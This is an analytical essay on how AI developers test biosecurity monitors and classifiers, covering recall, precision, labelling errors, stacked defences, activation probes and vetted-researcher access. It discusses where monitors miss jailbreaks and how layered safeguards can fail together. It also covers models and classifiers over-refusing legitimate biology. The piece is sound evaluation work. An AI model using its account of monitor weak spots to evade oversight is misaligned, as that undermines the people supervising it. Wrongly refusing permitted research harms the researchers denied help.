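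Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same science. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a set of tests for AI research assistants, argue that a biosecurity refusal test has no single correct answer, because acceptable risk is a sliding scale that depends on people's values and on how a society governs research. They would hold a public chatbot to a different standard from a service restricted to verified scientists. Two experts could therefore agree on what an answer would enable someone to do and still label it differently, because one gives more weight to the vaccine research that a block would delay.

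OpenAI acknowledges the problem under the heading "Policy Gray Areas". It writes that because experts do not fully agree on dual-use technologies, its policy may conflict with their assessments and some high-risk content may leak. It says the policy errs on the side of caution, which makes refusals of harmless questions more likely. OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word for GPT-5.

The reply is reasonable as a policy on blocking, because when experts disagree about a category of content, blocking it avoids the worse mistake. But it doesn't help with content that the policy allows and some experts consider dangerous, and it doesn't solve the measurement problem. When a company's labels follow its policy, a dangerous answer that the policy permits is labeled harmless, so letting it through never counts as a miss. This may have happened with ChatGPT agent, where a submission could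 score above the risk threshold and still be classed as allowed. OpenAI's reviewers may well have been right, given how easily rubrics overcount, but outsiders can't check, and the company that built the monitor made the final decision.

### What wrong labels do to recall

OpenAI relabelled misses in another test of GPT-5. Red teamers on a platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts against ten weapons rubrics, which produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. It concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that the other two were harmless answers the rubrics had wrongly scored as dangerous. Excluding those two raises recall from 96.7% to 100%.

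OpenAI was right to publish the 58 out of 60. But it didn't say whether any of the 58 were also false positives, and it would be odd if the rubrics were wrong only about conversations the monitor didn't flag. If a company corrects labels only among the misses, its recall can rise but not fall. Medical statisticians call this discrepant analysis and warn against using it to evaluate diagnostic tests.

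The effect on the 309 conversations from the o3 and o4-mini test depends on where the errors are:

| Labelling error | Caught | Harmful in total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 305 | 309 | 98.7% |
| The 4 misses were harmless | 305 | 305 | 100% |
| 30 of the catches were harmless | 275 | 279 | 98.6% |
| 20 more harmful conversations escaped both the red teamers and the monitor | 305 | 329 | 92.7% |

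The monitor missed only four of the conversations labeled dangerous. If those four labels are wrong, its detection rate rises to 100%, so one expert's opinion of four conversations could decide the headline figure. Thirty wrong labels among the conversations it caught would barely change the rate.

The last row is the most worrying, because the test would contain no sign of the error. Twenty such conversations are realistic only if the red teamers and the monitor tend to miss the same things, such as technical answers whose danger isn't obvious. If the red teamers held 10,000 conversations in all, they would have had to miss danger in only 0.2% of those they didn't flag, but the monitor would have had to miss the same twenty. If it missed 1.3% of dangerous conversations whether or not a red teamer had flagged them, the red teamers would have had to miss about 1,500 for the monitor to miss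 twenty of those.

A company could check by giving experts a random sample of the conversations that neither the red teamers nor the monitor had flagged. If there were 10,000 conversations in all, the experts would have to read about 1,450 and find nothing dangerous to be 95% confident that the red teamers and the monitor had missed fewer than twenty dangerous ones. At ten minutes each, that would take about 240 hours, or a quarter of the time the red teamers spent on the original campaign.

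## Why do tests of similar monitors report such different scores?

In July 2025, three months after the o3 and o4-mini test, OpenAI published scores for the two tiers of ChatGPT agent's monitor:

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Tell biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell weaponization and high-risk dual use from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.730 |

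OpenAI's reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of the dangerous examples in its test, about twelve times the 1.3% of dangerous conversations that its o3 monitor had missed. The two monitors are of the same kind, but OpenAI tested them on very different material, so the difference in scores is very weak evidence of which one is better.

The original table also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers. OpenAI doesn't define the term, but it presumably means the software nearly always ran and returned a verdict, whether or not the verdict was right.

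### What each tier had to find

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and answers that represented its ordinary traffic, with "synthetic" labels marking each as biology or not. These labels presumably came from an AI model, in which case the classifier found 96.0% of what another model labeled as biology. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 95%, so the 96.0% mostly confirms that the company hit its target. The precision is more informative, because it shows that about a quarter of what the classifier flagged was unrelated to biology.

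Most biology conversations are harmless ones about topics like homework, gardening or a rash. A classifier that recognises 96% of all biology conversations could recognise a higher or lower share of the few dangerous ones, and OpenAI didn't measure that share separately.

OpenAI deliberately made the test for the reasoning monitor hard. The two kinds of example it names are successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Neither kind includes the plainly dangerous answers that are easiest for a monitor to catch, whereas the o3 conversations may have contained many of them.

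### Testing a monitor on its predecessor's mistakes

OpenAI picked the old jailbreaks because the earlier monitor had missed them, so that monitor would have scored 0% on them. Any that the new monitor catches are therefore an improvement, but its score looks poor compared with one from an ordinary sample.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 dangerous conversations and its old monitor misses 130 of them, for a recall of 98.7%. The new monitor catches 100 of those 130 but misses 30 that the old one caught. It misses 60 in all, fewer than half as many as the old one, so its recall is 99.4%. If the developer tests it only on the 130 conversations the old monitor missed, its recall is 77%, and anyone who compared that with the old monitor's 98.7% would think the new monitor was much worse.

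That test also misses the 30 new mistakes, because the developer left out the conversations that the old monitor caught. To find these mistakes, the developer needs a second set of conversations that the old monitor handled correctly. OpenAI's borderline cases may partly serve this purpose, but the company doesn't say how it chose them.

Testing a monitor on past failures can also make it look better than it is. A reasoning monitor may give different verdicts on the same text between runs. If it misses certain borderline conversations half the time, the unchanged monitor will catch about half of those misses when it is run again. Developers also like to train a new monitor on the old one's mistakes, which can inflate its score if the same mistakes are in the test. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept its test examples out of training.

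The choice of examples can change a score dramatically. GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case, though the tests measured the model's own behaviour with no monitor. OpenAI found that Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time on a set of severe biology prompts drawn from synthetic data, red teaming and real traffic, but refused only 5.8% of the time on the prompts designed to beat its predecessors.

### Counting messages or conversations

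The o3 test counted whole conversations, while the set for ChatGPT agent consisted of prompts and answers. A tester who counts conversations may record a catch if the monitor stops any one of several dangerous answers. If a monitor catches 83.8% of single answers and its errors are independent, it will catch at least one of two dangerous answers 97.4% of the time and at least one of three 99.6% of the time. So one monitor could, in principle, produce both of OpenAI's figures.

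In practice the boost is smaller, because a monitor that misses one part of an exchange is more likely to miss the rest. The recall figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 give an idea of how much smaller:

| Field | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it probably means that the system flagged the prompt, the answer or both. If so, and if all three figures cover the same examples, independent errors would leave 1.3% of the biology examples undetected (12.3% × 10.3%). The actual figure is 5.2%, four times as high. When the system misses a dangerous prompt, it also misses the answer about 42% of the time, compared with 10% for answers in general. In cybersecurity the equivalent figure is 77%, and scanning the prompt as well as the answer adds less than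 one percentage point of recall.

### Precision depends on the mix

About one in three of the reasoning monitor's flags was wrong. To get from its precision to a false-positive rate, we also need h, the share of the test set that was harmful:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × h / (1 − h)

OpenAI didn't publish h. Its recall and precision are compatible with a wide range of values:

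| Share of the test set that was harmful | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 65% | 85% |

In the third row, with 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples, the monitor catches 419 of the harmful ones. Since these make up 64.7% of its flags, it must also have flagged about 229 harmless examples, or 46% of them. That rate would be very bad in ordinary use. But OpenAI apparently chose borderline harmless examples because they are hard to tell from dangerous ones, and the monitor should do much better on plainly harmless questions, such as one about photosynthesis.

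We can also keep the monitor in the third row the same and vary only the share of harmful examples in the test. When that share falls from 80% to 10%, the monitor's precision drops from 88% to 17% and its F1 from 0.86 to 0.28. A developer can therefore raise both numbers by adding harmful examples to the test, without changing the monitor. The topical classifier's higher F1 also doesn't show that it does its job better than the reasoning monitor, because the two scores come from different mixes of examples and different tasks.

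Recall doesn't depend on the mix in this way, but the uncertainty in its estimate depends on the number of harmful examples, which OpenAI didn't publish either. With 100 harmful examples, a 95% confidence interval around 83.8% would run from roughly 76% to 90%. With 1,000, it would narrow to 81% to 86%.

### Can the layers be multiplied?

Without its monitor, ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of the red teamers' difficult prompts, so it failed on 12.1%. The monitor had a miss rate of 16.2% on its own test. Because these rates come from separate tests, multiplying them to get about 2% doesn't reliably estimate the share of dangerous attempts that get through. OpenAI doesn't do this calculation, but it does argue that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and every layer of the monitoring system, which may lead readers to multiply the rates.

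The correct formula is:

share that gets past both = share on which the model fails × share of *those failures* that the monitor misses

The 12.1% shouldn't be multiplied by the 16.2% miss rate, because the 16.2% comes from a different set of examples. Nobody has published the monitor's miss rate on the prompts that beat ChatGPT agent. The share that gets past both could be anywhere from zero, if the monitor catches all of those prompts, to 12.1%, if it catches none. Using the o3 monitor's miss rate instead of 16.2% changes the result from 2% to 0.16%, but that rate is no better justified.

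Even with a single test set, multiplying the averages would probably give too low a number, because some prompts are difficult for both layers. Here is an invented set of 1,000 prompts with the same average failure rates as OpenAI's:

| | Prompts | Model fails | Monitor would miss | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 27 (3%) | 81 (9%) | 2 |
| Hard | 100 | 94 (94%) | 81 (81%) | 76 |
| All | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) | 162 (16.2%) | about 79 |

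Nearly 8% of these prompts get past both layers, four times the rate calculated from the averages. This happens even though the two layers fail independently within each group, which is the best a developer could hope for. Training refusals separately from the classifiers, as OpenAI does, can't remove difficulty that comes from the subject itself. If only a specialist would see why an answer is dangerous, the model and the monitor may both fail to detect the danger.

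Outside testers have seen the layers fail both separately and together. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals. According to OpenAI, the monitor then flagged the model's output in all but one case, where the jailbreak got past every layer. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI reports that FAR.AI thought this reliance could be a single point of failure. If so, the product would be less protected than its number of layers suggests.

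To measure how well the model and its monitor work together, a developer should run the monitor on the model's actual failures and count the attempts that led to them. The o3 test ran the monitor on such failures but left out the number of attempts. The GPT-5 campaign on Gray Swan's platform came closer. OpenAI reports that 0.98% of attempts succeeded against the model, and that the monitor would have missed two of the sixty examples it reviewed. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.03%, or about nine attempts in the whole campaign.

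This calculation is much better than the one for ChatGPT agent because both numbers describe the same attacks on the same model. It is still rough because OpenAI reviewed the same number of examples from each group of jailbreaks, regardless of the group's size, so misses in a large group would count for too little. If the two misses were harmless, as OpenAI concluded, the result is zero.

### A new model with an old test

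When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reprinted the July scores for both tiers. OpenAI explained that the same classifiers protected both products, so it had done no additional testing of them for this release. It did run the new model, without the monitor, on the two sets of prompts it had used for ChatGPT agent:

| Model without a monitor | Safe on experts' difficult prompts | Safe on risky prompts resembling traffic |
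|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 92.1% | 95.7% |

These scores are comparable because the prompts stayed the same. GPT-5 failed on a third fewer of the experts' prompts than ChatGPT agent had, but on slightly more of the other prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so the smaller difference could easily be noise.

Reusing the monitor's scores is reasonable for users' messages, since people are likely to ask a new model much the same things. It is harder to justify for the answers, because the same monitor is now classifying different text. GPT-5 tends to give general replies on dual-use topics instead of refusing outright, so more of its answers may fall near the line between low-risk and high-risk dual use, where monitors have the most trouble.

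The red-team campaigns checked the monitor against GPT-5's own answers, and the results were good, but they didn't show how often it would block harmless answers. The only precision figure in the GPT-5 card comes from the older test.

### What has OpenAI published since?

The 94.8% for GPT-5.6 is an end-to-end result, meaning OpenAI tested both tiers together. This improves on the 2025 table, where readers had to guess how the two tiers combined. The test material also changed. OpenAI used borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from its traffic, conversations that its investigators had found and wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in real use. Experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples.

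The rise from 83.8% to 94.8% doesn't measure a year's progress, because the newer score covers a different system and the newer description doesn't mention a set of past misses. OpenAI says only that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI also reports an early recall of 93.5% on tasks that represent an expert using AI to develop a new biological threat, which is a more advanced danger. It wrote six such tasks with help from outside specialists, had red teamers attempt them, and tested its safeguards on the "key prompts". It doesn't say how many prompts there were or what made them key. If the company picked the prompts that looked most dangerous, they may also have been the easiest to catch.

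Published results have lost some useful detail since 2025. Those for the GPT-5.6 monitor omit precision, the number of examples, and a separate figure for chemistry, although the safeguards are supposed to cover both biological and chemical risk. A single average could hide a serious weakness. If 6% of the test examples were about chemistry and the rest about biology, a monitor with 97% recall on biology and 60% on chemistry would still have 94.8% recall overall.

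It is also unclear which model the figure describes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, but the card gives one set of recall figures for all of them. Sol and Terra have classifiers that read the model's activations. Luna, the cheapest, doesn't, so its first tier has less information to use. In August 2026 OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna with the same safeguards. Because activation classifiers have to be tuned to a particular model, the recall reported in July may not hold exactly for the August version of Sol.

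OpenAI reports more about the models' own behaviour than about the monitor. For tests without a monitor, OpenAI publishes scores on harmless prompts as well as dangerous ones, and OpenAI added GPT-6 Astra to the series in September 2026:

| Model without a monitor | Safe on severe prompts | Safe on dual-use prompts | Did not wrongly refuse harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
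| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety scores fell slightly, but the share of harmless prompts wrongly refused fell from 30% to about 1%, as the last column shows. OpenAI had given up a little safety for a large gain in usefulness. Astra then recovered the safety while losing almost no usefulness. Readers need the wrongful refusal rate as well as recall to follow the monitor's development.

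The GPT-6 Astra card describes the monitor's test in almost the same words as the GPT-5.6 card, including the comparison with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's red-teaming results can't be compared directly with those in either card, because Anthropic counts the attacks that succeeded on a set of questions, while OpenAI's recall measures the share of dangerous examples that its monitor caught.

### An outside test of the same product

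SecureBio's figures are the most useful for comparing models because it gives each model the same BioTIER prompts. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of Sol's safeguards after the model's limited release. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best-scoring models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

OpenAI's monitor catches 94.8% of dangerous content, yet the product that uses it answers 34% of the prompts that SecureBio thinks it should refuse. This is probably in part because OpenAI and SecureBio disagree about what is dangerous. BioTIER follows the judgment of SecureBio's experts, while OpenAI's monitor applies OpenAI's policy, which allows a general answer to many dual-use questions. SecureBio also noted, in its assessment of Sol, that the answers that weren't refusals varied a lot in how risky they were.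 The 34% therefore shows how much the 94.8% depends on what OpenAI counts as dangerous, but it is not a rate of dangerous answers.

Without a precision figure, OpenAI's own results can't rule out that the monitor blocks nearly everything. The 99% from SecureBio's test largely rules that out, at least for prompts that are clearly safe.

GPT-6 Astra did better on the high-risk prompts. OpenAI reports that it refused 82.9% of them in SecureBio's test and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. BioTIER scores the whole product, so it can't separate the monitor's effect from the model's. But in both cards OpenAI describes the reasoning monitor as comparable to GPT-5.5's, while the model's own safety scores rose sharply, so most of the gain probably came from training the model.

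## How many legitimate conversations does a sensitive monitor block?

A developer has to run a monitor on harmless traffic to find out how often it mistakenly blocks a student, a doctor or a vaccine researcher, because red-team conversations show only what it misses. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a tiny error rate on them can produce far more false flags than true ones.

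### One true flag in a hundred

Precision depends on the monitor's recall r, its false-positive rate f and the base rate π (pi), which is the share of all conversations that are harmful. Out of N conversations, πN are harmful and the monitor flags rπN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags makes N cancel out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

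Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations and 100 of them are harmful. (The 100 is invented, because nobody knows the real base rate.) If its monitor has the 98.7% recall from the o3 test and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 99 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so its precision is about 1%.

| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
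|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. When harmful conversations are this rare, nearly all the improvement in precision has to come from lowering the false-positive rate.

A flag from this monitor is still strong evidence of harm. It raises the chance that a conversation is harmful about a thousandfold, from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. Even so, about 99% of the conversations the monitor flags are harmless.

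### Blocking an answer, banning a user

Whether a precision of 1% is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the monitor automatically blocks the answer, a harmless user loses one answer, which in this example happens in one conversation out of a thousand. The monitor makes about 100 wrongful blocks for each correct one, so it is worth running if a dangerous answer does more than 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block. It is easy to believe that an answer that helps someone make a biological weapon does that much harm. Automatic bans would be indefensible at the same precision because nearly everyone banned would be innocent.

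Even if the average number of wrongful blocks per harmful conversation caught is acceptable, catching one more may add too many. If the developer lowers the threshold to catch one more of the 100 harmful conversations, and this raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, the monitor wrongly blocks 90,000 more conversations.

Human reviewers who spend ten minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 1,680 hours to read all 10,100. If the 10 million conversations were one day's traffic, the company would need about 210 full-time reviewers, and each would see a harmful conversation about once every two days.

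Reviewers need information from outside the conversation, because a second flag on the same account is not enough to show that the user is dangerous. If flags were independent, two of them would make the user about ten times more likely to be dangerous than harmless. But flags are not independent, since a virologist whose work sets off the monitor on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday.

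In a 2026 case, Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked close to weapons research, without knowing whether they meant any harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a New York Times report. The researchers had reportedly got around geographic restrictions and taken steps to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic had this information in addition to their scientific questions, which alone might have looked much like anyone else's.

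### Which harmless conversations?

A false-positive rate is an average over the harmless conversations the tester used, and most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with biology. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 10,000 of 10 million harmless conversations, and all 10,000 are among the 1% that are about technical biology. The company can truthfully report a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even though its monitor blocks 10,000 of the 100,000 harmless biology conversations, or one in ten.

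A harmless test set has to include real biology close to the boundary with misuse, such as vaccine work, toxicology and laboratory troubleshooting. Legitimate medicine routinely involves dangerous substances. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

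Such conversations are expensive to label, and leaving out the disputed ones, as SecureBio did for BioTIER, makes the test easier. Testing only on borderline cases would greatly overstate how often the monitor blocks ordinary users. The sensible solution is to publish separate block rates for ordinary traffic and for legitimate biology.

The test sets of ordinary chat and biology conversations both need to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer needs to run it on about 30,000 independent harmless conversations without a single flag. Ordinary chat is plentiful enough, but assembling 30,000 expert-labeled biology conversations would be a major project.

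### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an attempt to lower false alarms and computing costs without making the monitor easier to beat. Its final version protected the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in two stages:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results.
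2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Anthropic estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. Anthropic found that the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the two stopped more saved jailbreaks than either did alone.

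Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, recording what the system would have done without letting it act on users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, 10 million exchanges would produce about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. The classifier would clear more than 99% of the escalations without the user noticing.

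The paper compares four generations of the system:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

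The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computing that the single exchange classifier does. Its refusal rate is nearly eight times lower than the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, which is the headline comparison, but only about a third lower than the rate for Anthropic's later version of that design. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

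Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack that drew answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The older design had 13 vulnerabilities, but in 695,000 attempts, three and a half times as many. If the two systems were equally strong and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the new system is not much weaker than the older one, but only modest evidence that it is stronger.

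The 0.05% covers all traffic, so a biologist can't use it to estimate how often their own conversations would be blocked. For most of its comparisons, Anthropic set the thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but it gave no figure.

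### Recall at what false-positive rate?

Lowering the threshold raises recall, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Other researchers can compare a result such as "90% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate" with their own if they use the same test material. The standard ROC curve is more useful because it plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, so readers can choose a false-positive rate they find acceptable and look up the recall.

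Researchers often reduce the ROC curve to the area under it, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, though nobody would run a monitor that blocks half of all harmless conversations. A usable monitor needs a false-positive rate below 1%, and those rates get only 1% of the weight.

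*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses a version of AUROC with a logarithmic scale. It covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. On biology tests with the open model Llama 3.1, the paper's new probe raised the ordinary AUROC only from 97.4% to 98.2%, but it raised the logarithmic score from 65.4% to 82.2%.

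They prefer the area under the curve over recall at a single false-positive rate because one point on the curve can be noisy. With 11,000 harmless conversations, for instance, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on the 11 that score highest.

### Why one technical word can set off an alarm

The new probe addresses the false alarms that Anthropic had noticed on scientific requests. A probe learns from exchanges that are each labeled only as harmful or harmless, with nothing to mark which words made them so. Names of pathogens and laboratory techniques appear often in the harmful exchanges, so the probe learns to count these terms as evidence of harm, even though legitimate experts use them too. Anthropic had already trained its probe on plenty of harmless technical material, but the false alarms continued, which led He and colleagues to suspect the way the probe adds up its evidence.

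Anthropic's probe scores each token and averages the scores over a moving window of 16 tokens. During training, the highest-scoring windows count for far more than the rest, so one alarming phrase can decide the result for an exchange thousands of tokens long. He and colleagues made two changes to the training:

- The score for an exchange is the average of its eight highest windows, so a high score needs support from more of the text.
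- The probe pays a penalty when its scores on a harmless exchange are uneven, which discourages isolated spikes.

Suppose the highest-scoring window in a harmless exchange scores 6 because it contains the name of a virus, and the next seven each score −2. The old weighting gives the exchange a score of almost 6, while the new method averages the eight windows and gives −1. In a harmful exchange where eight windows each score 3, both methods give 3. Only the new method ranks the harmful exchange as more dangerous.

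In practice, the windows overlap, so one extreme word raises the average of up to 16 neighbouring windows and, under the published formula, could fill all eight places by itself. Requiring several windows may therefore explain only part of the improvement. The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges because the dangerous passages in harmful ones may be far apart, and He and colleagues found that smoothing harmful exchanges as well made detection worse.

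In use, the probe keeps a running average as the text appears instead of waiting for the whole exchange to find the eight highest-scoring windows. The new method therefore changes what the probe learns in training but adds no computation when it runs.

He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in recall over strong earlier probes of this kind at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. They used two biology test sets. One mixes red-team conversations with harmless ones from WildChat, and the other contains both rule-breaking and permitted biology conversations. The table gives scores on the logarithmic scale for probes on two open models. The earlier probe's biology scores come from subtracting its ordinary-chat results from the published averages.

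| Model | Test set | Anthropic's earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Red-team and ordinary chat | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Biology conversations | 35.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Red-team and ordinary chat | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Biology conversations | 46.9% | 74.0% |

Most of the gain is on biology, which fits the method's aim of stopping alarms over technical words. With Llama 3.1, however, the new probe still scores only 68.3% on the biology conversations, compared with 96.0% on the set with ordinary chat. Another published design drops from 93.4% to 19.6%, so testing only against ordinary chat would have made the two look nearly equal. The harmful examples also differ between the sets, so the harmless ones may not account for the whole drop.

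He and colleagues also wrote a test in which alarming words appear in obviously harmless prompts. They combined 64 biological keywords with everyday settings such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections, then kept the 448 prompts that another AI model rated as clearly harmless. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main tests, and so did a language model they had trained as a classifier, so replacing the probe with a larger monitor wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

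The new method still fails on long conversations full of technical terms. When experts discuss dangerous biology for pages, suspicious material is spread across the text, as it would be in a real attack. The probe also wrongly flagged advice about a video game in which players spread a disease. A false-positive rate of 1% is much too high for blocking, since it would mean 100,000 wrongful blocks in 10 million conversations. The same rate would be fine for a first stage like Anthropic's, which sends 5.5% of traffic for a second check.

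### How much science is too much to block?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a weapon, and it didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous biology from the rest. Delaying the whole model until it had one would have made every other user wait weeks or months. Anthropic sent the blocked questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, so users whose questions were blocked by mistake still got an answer, though a worse one.

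On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, reducing these diversions by about 85% in its tests. If traffic stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 queries that were previously diverted now reach Fable, many of them everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic still deliberately blocks some questions that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

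But Anthropic didn't publish the classifier's recall before and after the change. It said only that it had verified the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. It also isn't entirely clear what fell by 85%. The August announcement applies the figure to all biology-related diversions, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

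The argument for blocking too much is that a wrongly blocked researcher can complain, use another tool or wait for a better classifier, but nobody can undo an epidemic. This is a strong argument for a temporary block on a new and very capable model. It gets weaker the longer the block lasts, because the block most hurts people working on vaccines and treatments, and delaying their work also leads to deaths. This harm is harder to see than an attack, so a company that counts only visible disasters will block too much.

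Professional researchers have gained little from the better classifier because Fable 5.1 still sends questions about life sciences research and development to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic blocks this material on purpose, so a more accurate classifier would block it more reliably.

### Access for vetted researchers

As a compromise, developers propose relaxing the monitor for people whose identity and work they have checked. In May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after checking by hand that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers select institutions a less restricted service.

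Both companies have since expanded the idea:

| Programme | What vetted users get |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's trusted access for biology | Its main models, for legitimate biological work |
| GPT-Rosalind | A separate OpenAI model built for life sciences research |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to the general programme to describe their organisation and what they plan to do. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI wants organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind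 for life sciences research* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a vetted biologist can get an answer from Mythos that the public can't get from Fable. The successor to Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, is also for vetted organisations only, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Vetting can also make the public monitor more precise. Suppose verified researchers account for 6,000 of the 10,000 false flags in the earlier example. If they move to a separate service and no attackers move with them, the public monitor still catches 99 harmful conversations but makes only 4,000 false flags, so its precision rises from 1% to 2.4%. Reviewers have far fewer conversations to read, and the public monitor no longer blocks the researchers' work.

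The weak point is the condition that no attacker moves with them. A university can confirm that someone works there but not what they intend, and an outsider could steal a vetted account. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2025 that the whole system's safety would depend partly on the participants' own security, but it considered the remaining risk minimal because of its vetting and strict conditions. The block on weaponization would also still apply to vetted users of ChatGPT agent.

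Vetting organisations also favours researchers who belong to one. A student, an independent scientist or a small laboratory without a compliance office may be unable to qualify despite having a good reason to ask. Access can also depend on location. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it limited access to some US organisations and said it was working with the US government to add partners in other countries. Until they qualify, researchers elsewhere have to use the public model, whose monitor is the most likely to wrongly flag their work as an attack.

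## What do live attackers reveal that saved conversations cannot?

A live campaign shows how a monitor performs against people who are trying to beat it, because attackers can work out what triggered a block and try a better approach the next day. Saved conversations can't show this because the people in them never encountered the new monitor's blocks.

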